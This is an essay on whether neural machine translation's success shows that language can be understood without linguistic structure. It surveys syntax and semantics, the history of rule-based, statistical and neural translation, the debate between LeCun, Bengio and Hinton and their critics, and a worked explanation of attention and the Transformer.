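# Does the success of neural machine translation show that language can be understood without linguistic structure?

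## Linguistic structure, gist and the three ways of building a translation system

Machine translation is the use of computers to turn text in one language into text in another. Since the mid-2010s the best systems have been neural networks that learn from example translations, and they overtook older systems whose designers gave them grammar. Linguistic structure is the way the parts of a sentence group together and relate to each other. Whether the success of neural systems shows that language can be understood without it depends on what counts as structure, and on how much of a sentence a system must translate correctly to count as understanding it.

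### What linguistic structure covers

"The doctor the lawyer helped left" is an awkward but grammatical English sentence. It means that a lawyer helped a doctor, and the doctor left. "Whom" after "doctor" would make it easier to read, but English lets the writer drop it, so the reader has to work out from word order how the six words fit together.

Syntax describes the grouping. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, define a constituent as a group of words that behaves as a single unit. One sign of such a unit is that it can stand where other units of its kind stand, for instance before a verb. "The doctor the lawyer helped" passes that test, since "they" can replace all five words and leave the good sentence "They left". A syntax tree records the groups and how they nest (a noun phrase is a group built around a noun, a verb phrase one built around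 a verb):

```
sentence
├── noun phrase
│   ├── noun phrase: the doctor
│   └── clause
│       ├── noun phrase: the lawyer
│       └── verb phrase: helped ___
└── verb phrase: left
```

The blank after "helped" matters most because it stands for the verb's object, which the tree links to "the doctor" three words earlier. The tree also makes "the doctor" the subject of "left", although "the lawyer" is closer.

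A thematic role is the part that a participant plays in an event. Jurafsky and Martin (2023), in *Semantic Role Labeling*, list about ten common ones, among them the agent, who causes the event by choice, and the theme, the participant whom the event affects most directly. For the doctor sentence they come out like this:

| Event | Agent | Theme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| helping | the lawyer | the doctor |
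| leaving | the doctor | (none) |

Roles differ from grammatical subjects and objects. The window is the object in "John broke the window" and the subject in "The window broke", but it is the theme in both. Linguists have never agreed on a full list of roles or on their exact definitions. For example, one could fairly call the doctor the beneficiary of the helping rather than its theme. But nobody disputes who helped whom, which is what a translator has to preserve.

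A logical form writes the same information in a notation with exact rules of inference. Leaving out tense, and writing *l* for the lawyer, one version is:

$$\exists e\,[\text{Leaving}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e, d)]$$

$$d = \iota x\,[\text{Doctor}(x) \land \exists e'\,(\text{Helping}(e') \land \text{Agent}(e', l) \land \text{Theme}(e', x))]$$

In words, the formula means that there was an event of leaving whose agent was *d*, where *d* is the one doctor *x* such that there was an event of helping whose agent was the lawyer and whose theme was *x*. The symbol ι stands for "the one such that"; the textbook *Invitation to formal semantics* (2025) uses it in the same way for "the textbook on semantics". The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed treating verbs as descriptions of events. Wellwood (2026), in *Events and Argument Structure*, gives the observation behind this idea: "Jones buttered the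 toast in the kitchen" implies "Jones buttered the toast". If the sentence is a list of conditions on one event, joined by "and", the implication follows because one can always drop a condition from such a list. Similarly, the formula implies that the lawyer helped somebody and that a doctor left, but not that the lawyer left.

The term "linguistic structure" includes more than the structure of single sentences. The contents list of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) has a volume on annotating linguistic structure, which also covers parts of speech, what pronouns refer to, and the coherence of whole texts.

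"The doctor the lawyer helped left" and "The lawyer the doctor helped left" contain the same six words but differ in who helped and who left. This is an example of compositionality: the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. A representation that keeps only the parts cannot distinguish the two sentences. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, describe the standard example, the bag of words, which records how often each word occurs but discards the order. Both sentences have the same counts, with "the" twice and "doctor", "lawyer", "helped" and "left" once each, so no procedure can recover from those counts who left.

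Systematicity is a property of whoever understands the language. English speakers who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". The usual explanation is that they know the words and a way of combining them that they can apply to any words that fit.

### What a gist keeps and what it loses

Often a reader needs only the gist of a text, its general meaning, which can be recovered even when some relations or details are wrong. Translating for this purpose is called gisting. Forcada, Scarton and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires*, contrast it with dissemination, where somebody corrects the machine's draft and publishes it. They point out that an otherwise perfect translation from Russian that lacks every "a" and "the" would probably do for gisting but would need a lot of work before publication.

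By number of words, gisting is by far the main use of machine translation. Google Translate alone handles hundreds of billions of words a day, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026) in *Machine Translation*. Gisting was also the original purpose. Vauquois (1976), in *Automatic Translation*, recalled that for almost fifteen years people wanted the technology only for gathering information from foreign publications, which is why American systems always translated into English and Soviet ones into Russian.

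Forcada and colleagues measured how much a machine translation helps such a reader. They took German documents that four systems had translated into English in December 2015, picked one important sentence from a professional translation of each document, and removed a tenth or a fifth of its words. Sixty English speakers then tried to fill the gaps, mostly with a machine translation as a hint. They filled 58% of the gaps correctly with the hint and about 20% without it. The translations clearly conveyed a lot of information, and probably none of the four systems was neural.

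However, the test can hardly detect errors in relations, as the doctor sentence shows. Suppose a system produces "The doctor who helped the lawyer left" when the correct translation is "The doctor the lawyer helped left". A sentence this short would get one gap, and when readers had a hint, the experimenters removed only content words, never words like "the". The reader sees "The ___ the lawyer helped left", looks at the mistranslation given as a hint, and correctly writes "doctor". The reader would also answer correctly if the gap fell on "lawyer", "helped" or "left", even though the translation reverses who helped whom.

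Gist comes in degrees, and different renderings lose different things:

| Rendering | What it keeps | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor whom the lawyer helped left. | everything | nothing |
| The doctor who helped the lawyer left. | the people, the two events, who left | who helped whom |
| The doctor helped the lawyer, who left. | the people and the two events | who helped whom, who left |
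| Doctor, lawyer, help, leave. | the topic | every relation |

The last row is enough for a reader who wants to know whether a web page is about doctors and lawyers, but a reader deciding who owes whom a fee needs the first row.

A correct translation and a wrong one can look almost the same. In German, the original sentence is "Der Arzt, dem der Anwalt half, ging" and the second row is "Der Arzt, der dem Anwalt half, ging". The only difference is that "dem" and "der" have swapped places. Readers can often repair such a slip from knowledge of the world. If a garbled text has a mouse catching a cat, most people will guess what happened. But a lawyer can help a doctor as easily as a doctor can help a lawyer, so here only the structure shows who helped whom.

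### Rules, statistics and networks

Until about 1990, builders of translation systems mostly wrote down by hand what the machine needed to know. How much it needed to know was the main design choice, and Bernard Vauquois, who led the research group at Grenoble, gave his name to the usual picture of it, the Vauquois triangle:

```
                interlingua
                /         \
         semantics ----- semantics
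            /                 \
        syntax ------------- syntax
          /                     \
      words ------------------- words
   source text              target text
```

The left side of Vauquois's triangle represents analysis of the source sentence, and the right side represents generation of the target sentence. Each horizontal line represents transfer, the step from one language to the other. At the bottom, a direct system translates word by word using a large bilingual dictionary. Higher up, a transfer system analyzes the source sentence into a syntax tree or thematic roles, converts that into its counterpart in the target language, and generates a sentence from the result. At the top, both languages share one representation of meaning, the interlingua, so no transfer is needed. Vauquois reasoned that deeper analysis makes transfer easier. With ideally deep analysis, a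 single structure would serve for every paraphrase of a sentence in every language.

For the Russian–French system at Grenoble, for example, Vauquois and Boitet (1985), in *Automated Translation at Grenoble University*, report 4,450 lines of grammar for analysing Russian, 1,050 for generating French and only 380 for structural transfer between them, plus dictionaries. Analysis in their systems aimed to reduce different wordings to one form. In "The compound includes carbon", "Carbon is included in the compound" and "the inclusion of carbon in the compound", the compound and the carbon fill the same two slots of "include" after analysis. Transfer rules could then use the result. In their example from English, "look" becomes *regarder* if analysis has found that its object comes with "at", and *chercher* if it comes with "for".

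Writing linguistic structure by hand took a lot of work, much of it spent on ambiguity. In *Bernard Vauquois' contribution to the theory and practice of building MT systems*, Boitet (1988) gives the example "He types on a computer on his desk on weekdays", where grammar alone does not settle what each of the three phrases beginning with "on" belongs to. He reports that a later Grenoble grammar of French had about 170 rules describing constructions and about 350 for choosing between competing analyses. Vauquois also gave up on translating through meaning alone, the top of the triangle, because it lost all trace of how the author had put things and produced no translation at all if the analysis failed. His later systems kept several levels of analysis side by side, so that if one failed they could fall back on a lower one. Kay notes in *Translation*, a set of lecture slides, that commercial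 systems did not follow the triangle closely.

Around 1990 researchers at IBM replaced the rules with statistics, which they drew from collections such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, kept in both English and French. Given a foreign sentence *f*, their approach looks for the English sentence *e* that maximises

$$P(e) \times P(f \mid e)$$

The first factor measures how likely *e* is as English, and the second how likely *f* is as a translation of it. In the simplest of IBM's models, the second factor ignores word order, so the system has the same problem with the German doctor sentence as the bag of words does. "The doctor the lawyer helped left" and "The lawyer the doctor helped left" have the same *P*(*f* | *e*), so the system picks whichever is more likely as English.

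Phrase-based systems, many of them built on the Moses toolkit, did better by storing translations of short runs of neighbouring words, called "phrases" whether or not a linguist would consider them constituents. If the training text paired "dem der Anwalt" with "whom the lawyer", the system stored the relation that matters without representing subject or object. But the stored run no longer matches if a few other words come between "dem" and "der Anwalt".

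Other statistical systems did use syntax, through synchronous grammars, whose rules build a tree in each language at once. A rule for English and Japanese might pair the order verb, object, "to"-phrase with the order "to"-phrase, object, verb, which turns "wrote a letter to a friend" into "friend to letter wrote", as Japanese requires. According to *A Tale of Two Sequences* (Bastings, 2020), phrase-based methods dominated the field's yearly competition for more than a decade. But *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2020) credits syntax-based systems with notable success on Chinese and German, whose syntax differs a lot from that of English. In the statistical period, then, building in grammar seems to have helped where the two languages' word orders were very different.

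Neural machine translation uses a single network that learns from sentences paired with their translations. The network converts the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers) and produces the translation piece by piece, with an operation called attention weighting the source words at each step. Google's 2016 system is a well-known example, and around that time such networks outperformed the best syntax-based systems in competition. The encyclopedia article *Machine Translation* (2026) says that this approach gives up detailed insight into the linguistic processes involved.

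### Three places where structure can be

In the plainest sense, a standard neural translator works without linguistic structure because its designers built none in. Built-in structure is what designers put into a system's inputs, architecture or rules, like the Grenoble grammars or the rule that moves a Japanese verb to the end. Boitet was already arguing in 1988 that designers need not make a machine translate as a person does, since planes fly without flapping their wings.

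A network may also learn linguistic structure that nobody built into it. Representing the doctor as the one who was helped makes it easier to choose correctly between "dem der" and "der dem", and training reinforces whatever improves the translation. Such learned structure is hard to see, because no single number in a vector need stand for "object of *helped*". Ferrone and Zanzotto call a representation decodable if the symbols can still be recovered from it. Belinkov and colleagues tested this on translation networks that had learned from plain sequences of words. They trained small classifiers to predict grammatical labels from the networks' vectors, and found a good deal of linguistic information there. Jurafsky and Martin even suggest that such a network can be viewed as an interlingua system, which would put its vectors at the top of the triangle.

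The speakers in the Canadian proceedings and their translators arranged their words according to English or French grammar. The text contains no syntax trees, but grammar shaped every sentence, so a network that learns from millions of these sentences learns from the products of structure, even though its builders never mention structure.

Arguments about neural translation go wrong when they confuse the structure of language, the structure designers build into a system, and the structure the system learns. The fact that the builders supplied no grammar does not show that understanding requires none, because the network may have learned grammar from the text. If it did, its success is evidence that grammar can be learned, and little evidence that a system can do without it. Similarly, finding syntax in a network's vectors does not show that designers should have put it there, and may show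 that they had no need to. Nor does the fact that language has structure mean that a good translator must represent it. Much of what readers want from a translation is gist, and a system can convey much of that using words, stock phrases and plausibility. It goes wrong mainly on sentences such as "The lawyer helped the doctor", where the reverse is equally plausible.

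## The argument from translation success, in three strengths

The best-known version of the argument takes up only a few sentences in a 2015 *Nature* review article by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The article is about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and translation is one of its examples.

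They described a system of two networks. An encoder reads an English sentence one word at a time and ends with a single vector. Training makes this vector a good representation of the thought that the sentence expresses, so they called it a "thought vector". A decoder starts from the thought vector and computes the probability that each French word comes first in the translation. The system picks a word, feeds it back into the decoder to get probabilities for the second word, and continues until it produces a full stop.

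LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called this a "rather naive" way to translate, but it had quickly become competitive with the best systems of the time. They thought its success raised serious doubts about "whether understanding a sentence requires anything like the internal symbolic expressions" that inference rules operate on. They thought it fitted better with the idea that everyday reasoning consists of many simultaneous analogies, each adding some plausibility to a conclusion.

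The logical form of "The doctor the lawyer helped left" is a symbolic expression of this kind. Its symbols have no content of their own. Replacing "Doctor" with "P17" throughout would leave every inference intact, because the rules depend only on whether two symbols are the same. A neural network's word vectors, by contrast, can be more or less similar. In an example from LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, a network that learns to predict the next word in news stories ends up with very similar vectors for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", so most of what it learns about one day carries over to the other.

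Two years later, Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues made a stronger claim in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* (2017). They wrote that recent improvements in computer vision, machine translation and question answering were possible "precisely because they avoided these limitations by foregoing symbolic compositionality altogether". The limitation, in their view, is that an explicitly compositional representation plays down the complicated ways in which features of a situation interact, while a system without one can respond to subtler influences of context. Their example from translation was Google's multilingual system, which could even translate between languages it had never seen paired in training.

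So LeCun, Bengio and Hinton doubted that a translator needs symbolic structure, while Hansen and colleagues thought that such structure gets in the way.

### The view they were arguing against

Both groups were arguing against a tradition whose classic statement is a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn started from systematicity. They explained it by saying that the mind has separate representations of dogs, cats and chasing and combines them according to the position each one fills. On this account, anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" must also be able to understand "cats chase dogs".

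Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks offer no such guarantee, since one could just as easily build a network that handles the first sentence and not the second. They would count a network designed to provide the guarantee as a way of implementing a symbol system, much as a chip implements a program. Their standard therefore concerns what a system is guaranteed to be able to do. A network could translate most sentences well and still fail to meet it, and only tests on new combinations of known words would show this.

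Hansen and colleagues were replying to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), which defended compositional knowledge for a different reason, namely that people learn a lot from very few examples. Someone who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle once can think of it as two wheels joined by a platform, with a post on the platform holding the handlebars. That is enough to recognise other vehicles of the type and to sketch new ones. Lake and colleagues had written a program that represents handwritten characters in a similar way, as pen strokes and relations between strokes. It learned new characters from a single example as well as people do, and better than the deep networks they compared it with.

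Translation is a weak counterexample to this position. Lake and colleagues wrote that their article had little bearing on AI that does not try to emulate human thought, an approach they called perfectly reasonable. A network that learns to translate from millions of sentence pairs does not show that anybody could learn to translate from a few.

### Premises and conclusions

Neither the 2015 review nor the 2017 commentary sets out the argument step by step. Written out, it draws on five premises:

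1. Neural networks translate well.
2. Their designers built no linguistic structure into them.
3. The networks did not learn any linguistic structure in training either.
4. Neural networks translate better than systems with built-in structure, and they do so because they lack it.
5. A system that translates a sentence well understands it.

Three conclusions of increasing strength can follow, depending on which premises one accepts:

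| Conclusion | Premises | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design claim: linguistic structure need not be built in for a system to translate well | 1, 2 | one working system |
| Absence claim: systems that translate well contain and use no linguistic structure | 1, 2, 3 | a look at what the networks represent and use |
| Obstacle claim: a commitment to explicit structured representations makes systems worse | 4 | the same system with and without the structure |

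The design claim is about what is possible, so a single case is enough to support it. The view that structure must be built in implies that no system can translate well otherwise, and one good neural translator refutes that. Premise 2 is open to quibbles, because designers always decide how a network splits and orders its input. But the 2015 encoder became competitive without anyone giving it a list of subjects and objects.

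The same translator leaves the absence claim open, because a network's success does not show what it learned. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton doubted the need for "internal symbolic expressions", which is a narrower category than linguistic structure, so they did not assert premise 3. In the German doctor sentence, a network could have memorised whether to choose "dem der" or "der dem" for doctors and lawyers. If it also chooses correctly for a nurse and a plumber, and for any other pair, its vectors must carry the information about who helped whom in a form the decoder can use. That information is linguistic structure, and a network could have it without containing anything like a formula.

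This makes the absence claim harder to defend as translations get better. A defender can reply that networks still get some of these sentences wrong, but to that extent premise 1 is true only for gist, and it is much less surprising that a system can convey gist without structure.

A little probability notation shows where the evidence counts. Let *S* be the success of neural translation, *N* the hypothesis that understanding a sentence needs structured representations, and *L* the hypothesis that networks can learn such representations from text. Then roughly

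$$P(S \mid N, \neg L) \ll P(S \mid N, L) \approx P(S \mid \neg N)$$

If linguistic structure is necessary and networks cannot learn it, neural translation should rarely be good. Its success is therefore strong evidence against that combination, which is more or less what Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers had expected. But success is about equally likely whether networks learn the structure they need or don't need any, so it doesn't favor either explanation.

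### The obstacle claim and its confounds

The obstacle claim is causal, so it is not enough to show that neural systems beat systems with grammar. The two kinds of system also differ in many other ways, including the amount of data and computation and the use of vectors instead of symbols for words. Hansen and colleagues cited three successful networks, but none of the citations is to a comparison of systems that differ only in structure.

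One of their examples already had an explanation that did not involve giving up compositionality. For computer vision, they cited the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to recognise a thousand kinds of object in about a million images. The network nearly halved the error rate of the competing approaches. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton attributed that result to efficient use of graphics processors, a simpler type of artificial neuron, a technique called dropout that makes networks generalise better, and extra training images made by distorting the existing ones.

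Translation raises a further problem, because the phrase-based systems that came before neural ones mostly used no syntax. A neural system's lead over them therefore cannot come from dropping grammar. Hansen and colleagues could answer that a table of phrases is still symbolic, since it treats each word as an item that either matches or does not. That is a fair reply, but it would shift the blame from grammar to the lack of any measure of similarity between words, and one could fix that and keep the grammar.

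The history of rule-based translation offers a better case for the obstacle claim. Most of the rules in the later Grenoble grammar of French served only to choose between competing analyses. A system that commits to one analysis early and passes on only that one will carry any mistake into the translation, even if a later word would have corrected it. A network can leave the choice open until it has to produce a word. This is probably close to what Hansen and colleagues meant by sensitivity to context. But this problem counts against settling on a single analysis too early, which a designer could avoid by giving the system several weighted analyses.

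### From translating to understanding

All three conclusions in the table are about translation systems. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton drew a conclusion about understanding, so they also needed premise 5. That premise is more plausible for some parts of understanding than for others.

Logical forms are useful mainly for inference. A translator can render "Jones buttered the toast in the kitchen" and "Jones buttered the toast" perfectly into French without connecting them, so its success is little evidence of whether it could infer the second from the first, or of what it would need to do so. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) doubted the need for expressions "manipulated by using inference rules", but translation would have made little use of those rules.

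Bengio, LeCun and Hinton later drew a similar line in *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2021 Turing lecture. They put immediate language understanding, along with recognising objects, among the tasks that feel effortless to people. They contrasted these with tasks that people solve through a deliberate sequence of steps, and described deep learning for the deliberate kind as still in its infancy. By that division, translation in 2015 was at most evidence about the effortless kind of understanding.

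### What the proponents grant

A good deal in the 2015 review counts against the absence claim. It attributes networks' ability to generalise to distributed representations, in which many features together describe each word and each feature helps describe many words. With *n* yes-or-no features a network can represent 2ⁿ combinations, so twenty features are enough for more than a million. The network can learn what each feature means from a small fraction of the combinations and then handle combinations it has never seen.

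However, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that the advantage depends on the process that generates the data having "an appropriate componential structure". If the right French for every English sentence were arbitrary, knowing how to translate "dogs chase cats" would not help with "dogs chase birds". Features would be useless, and the network would have to memorise each pair. The naive method works on real languages because their sentences have parts that contribute to the whole in regular ways. In the same article, they listed text among the signals that form compositional hierarchies, and described word vectors as a way of breaking up structured relationships into many "micro-rules".

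By 2021, Bengio and colleagues had gone further, writing that deep networks excel because they exploit "a particular form of compositionality", in which each layer combines the features of the layer below in many different ways. They also granted that people can interpret very improbable combinations of familiar concepts, as long as these follow syntactic and semantic patterns they already know, and that current systems handled such combinations less well. This is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about systematicity. They also adopted the goals of the old symbolic programme, such as splitting knowledge into pieces that recombine easily and handling abstract variables, but wanted networks to achieve them with vectors of real numbers.

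Hansen and colleagues granted less, but in most of their commentary they argued only for the design claim. They wrote that networks can show rule-like behaviour without explicit rules built into them, and that people gradually build "structured knowledge" as they learn. Someone who thinks structure emerges from learning has no reason to think it is absent afterwards. The exception is their sentence about translation, where they credited the gains to giving up symbolic compositionality "altogether".

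### Early replies and possible answers

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) replied to all their commentators together in *Ingredients of intelligence*, but did not discuss the translation example. The closest they came was citing a paper on neural translation when they listed selective attention among the building blocks from psychology and computer science that researchers had successfully added to networks.

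They answered the general charge that symbolic compositionality is limiting by saying that they had found it useful, but that other forms might suit neural networks better. For example, a network that represents separate objects in a scene has a minimal kind of symbol. They did not object to architectures that seem to have no symbols, and expected defenders of symbols to point to internal states that effectively work as symbols. But they thought genuine compositionality was unlikely to emerge from gradient-based learning, the gradual adjustment of connections to reduce error, in a relatively generic network. In the notation above, they doubted *L*. Forbus and Gentner (2017) were blunter in the same exchange. In *Evidence from machines that learn and think like people*, they wrote that simulating human reasoning on tasks such as analogy takes 10 to 100 relations per example, and that the distributed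 representations of the day had trouble handling one or two.

The earliest reply from a linguist was Manning's *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015). He praised neural translation as a first sign of what deep systems could do with language, though he noted that the gains in language processing so far were smaller than the 25% or 50% cuts in error seen elsewhere. That reservation soon ceased to apply to neural translation. His other argument, which does not depend on scores, was that understanding a new and complex sentence requires constructing its meaning from its words and expressions. He hoped more people would ask whether deep learning systems can do this. The proponents can accept all of it, because Manning left open whether designers supply the method of combination or the network learns it.

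Manning also gave them a good argument. Some words do not fit the categories that a traditional syntax tree requires. In Samuel Butler's phrase "the getting the gold into Erewhon", "getting" follows "the", as a noun does, and takes an object, as a verb does. A system that must label it one or the other loses information, while a vector can represent a word that is partly both. This is a reason to store structure in vectors rather than discrete labels, but the structure is still there, since "the gold" is still the object of "getting".

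Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, described the technique as "essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns". He also wrote that it so far had no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause. The description is accurate for a translation system, which at every step chooses among many thousands of classes, one for each possible next word. But the proponents can answer that this describes the task and leaves open how the network does it. To choose the right next word in the doctor sentence, a network may well have to keep track of the clause inside the clause. Calling networks pattern classifiers does not settle whether a particular network does so.

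Marcus (2022) recalls in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that LeCun's first reaction to his defence of symbols was to call it "mostly wrong". Four years later, Browning and LeCun wrote in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* that the main question is whether symbol manipulation has to be hard-coded or can be learned, and they credited large language models with some ability to manipulate symbols and some compositionality. In effect, they defended the design claim and gave up the absence claim. Marcus replied that of course symbol manipulation might be learnable, although he had always thought it unlikely. He added that how a system acquires symbols is separate from whether it uses them, so a network that has learned to use them is still a hybrid of the neural and symbolic approaches.

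Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how much to build in. Marcus pointed to LeCun's own best-known work, the convolutional network for images, as proof that a built-in constraint can make learning far more efficient. This is a counterexample to the idea that everything built in is a burden. The proponents can answer that a convolutional network assumes very little, mainly that nearby pixels belong together and that the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. Thousands of lines of Russian grammar assume far more, and each additional line could be wrong about some sentence.

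## How a neural translator works and what it assumes about language

A neural translator splits the source text into tokens, turns the tokens into vectors, encodes them, and then decodes the translation one token at a time. Examining each step shows how much the system assumes about language.

### Tokens and vectors

Early neural systems used whole words as tokens. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept the 30,000 most frequent words of English and of French and replaced every other word with a single marker for "unknown". This lowered their scores a lot. On BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one, their best network scored 28.5 and the phrase-based Moses system scored 33.3. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored slightly higher than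 Moses, 36.2 to 35.6.

Later systems solved the problem with subword tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, until the list of tokens reaches a chosen size. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used one list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. A frequent word is usually one token and a rare word several, so the system can spell out words that were not in its training data. The merges depend only on frequency, though they may happen to separate a prefix from a stem.

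Each token on the list has its own vector, which is 512 numbers long in Vaswani and colleagues' system. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network, without anyone labeling "doctor" as a noun.

### What training rewards

Let *x* be the source sentence and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ the tokens of its translation. Training adjusts the network to make this sum as large as possible over all the sentence pairs in the training data:

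$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each term is the log probability that the network gives to the correct next token, given the source sentence and the correct tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability, the sum is the log probability of the whole translation. Bastings points out that every earlier token can affect the next one, so the calculation does not take the shortcut of using only the last few words.

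The formula has no terms for subjects, objects or trees, but a network can lower its loss by getting them right. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, "Der Arzt, dem der Anwalt half, ging" has nine tokens. Who helped whom depends almost entirely on the fourth, "dem", because the nominative "der Anwalt" more or less has to follow it. A network that cannot tell who helped whom, and splits the probability evenly between "dem" and "der", has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on that token and none on the other eight. Training therefore pushes the network only weakly to learn the relation, and not at all in sentences where plausibility already gives the answer.

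When the trained system translates, it has no correct translation to refer to, so it uses its own earlier output to predict what comes next. It normally keeps several promising partial translations at each step, a procedure called beam search, and returns the most probable translation it has found.

### One vector for the whole sentence

In the encoder-decoder that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton described in 2015, the encoder computes a new vector at each source word from that word and the previous vector. It passes only the last vector to the decoder.

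That vector has the same size however long the sentence is. In the version Bahdanau and colleagues tested, it had 1,000 numbers, and translation quality dropped sharply as sentences grew longer. One of their test sentences says that a doctor may admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The network translated this as *en fonction de son état de santé*, "based on his state of health". The translation kept the topic but lost the relation between status, health and the doctor.

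Their remedy was to keep a vector for every source word and let the decoder draw on all of them, in different proportions at each step. The encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so each word's vector also reflects what comes after it. Before producing a word, the decoder gives every source word a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the vectors, an operation called attention. With the same data and training procedure, attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8, and quality no longer fell with length, even for sentences of fifty words or more. A network with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, still higher than the 17.8 of the network without attention trained on sentences of up to 50.

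The network learned which words correspond by learning to translate, without being told. Its attention weights mostly look sensible. To translate "European Economic Area" into French, it drew on "Area" to produce *zone*, then on "Economic" for *économique* and "European" for *européenne*.

### The Transformer and one step worked out

The network of Bahdanau and colleagues still read sentences word by word. In "The doctor the lawyer helped left", information about "doctor" had to pass through three successive updates to reach "helped". Vaswani and colleagues removed the word-by-word reading and kept the attention. They called the result the Transformer, and its formula for attention is:

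$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The position gathering information supplies a query, a row of *Q*. Each position it can gather from supplies a key, a row of *K*, and a value, a row of *V*. To score a position, the model takes the dot product of its key and the query, multiplying them number by number and adding up the products, then divides by the square root of *d*ₖ, the number of entries in each of these two vectors. The softmax turns the scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

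Suppose the system is translating *la maison bleue* and has produced "the". The next word should be "blue". The query comes from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder's vectors for the three French words. The numbers here are invented, but *d*ₖ is 64, as in the original Transformer, so the divisor is 8:

| | la | maison | bleue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dot product of query and key | 8 | 16 | 32 |
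| Score, after dividing by 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| *e* to the power of the score | 2.7 | 7.4 | 54.6 |
| Weight, after dividing by the total of 64.7 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The decoder then receives 0.04 times the value for *la*, plus 0.11 times the value for *maison*, plus 0.84 times the value for *bleue*. Further layers turn this mixture into a probability for every token on the list, and "blue" should get the highest. At the next step the query is different, because "blue" is now part of the translation, and most of the weight should go to *maison*. This gives the correct English order without a rule that swaps nouns and adjectives. Without the division by 8, *bleue* would have got practically all the weight, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extreme weights leave the model almost no signal to learn from during training.

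Weight on the noun, like the small weight on *maison*, is needed when translating in the other direction. To translate "blue" into French, the system has to give some weight to "house", because the gender of *maison* decides between *bleu* and *bleue*. Bahdanau and colleagues made the same point about "the man", where the choice of *l'* depends on the following word.

The Transformer uses attention in three places. The encoder uses it to update each source word with information from every other source word. The decoder uses it to update each position with information from the translation so far, and a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity so that their weights are zero. The decoder also uses attention to draw information from the encoder, as in the worked example. Each layer runs eight such computations, called heads, in parallel with different learned matrices, and the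 encoder and decoder have six layers each. The model scored 28.4 BLEU on English to German, two points above the best earlier result, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors.

### Translating between languages never paired in training

Hansen and colleagues' example of success without symbolic compositionality was Google's multilingual system. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) used a single network for several languages. They changed only the data, adding a marker naming the target language to the start of each source sentence. They could then request translation between a pair of languages that the network had not been trained on, which they called zero-shot translation. For instance, they trained one network on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, then asked it to translate Portuguese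 to Spanish.

| System for Portuguese to Spanish | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| Zero-shot, after training on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.6 |
| Zero-shot, after training on both pairs in both directions | 24.8 |
| Phrase-based, in two steps through English | 29.0 |
| Neural, in two steps through English | 30.9 |
| Neural, trained on Portuguese–Spanish pairs | 31.5 |

It was surprising that this worked at all. But the zero-shot translations between Portuguese and Spanish were clearly worse than translations through English, even those made with the old phrase-based method, although the two languages are very similar. From Spanish to Japanese, the zero-shot score was 9.1, about half the 18.0 for translation through English.

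Johnson and colleagues thought that the network might have learned a form of interlingua, the shared representation of meaning at the top of Vauquois's triangle. To check, they took 74 sentences, each in English, Japanese and Korean, and had a network translate them between all three languages. They then plotted the vectors that attention passed to the decoder. The points clustered by sentence, regardless of language. In the network for Portuguese and Spanish, however, the vectors for many zero-shot translations lay in a large separate region, and these translations tended to be worse.

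The clusters are good evidence that a sentence and its translations get similar vectors, but they provide little evidence about whether those vectors record who did what to whom. Gist is enough to distinguish a sentence about the stratosphere from 73 others. The test would have been demanding only if it had included pairs like "the lawyer helped the doctor" and "the doctor helped the lawyer".

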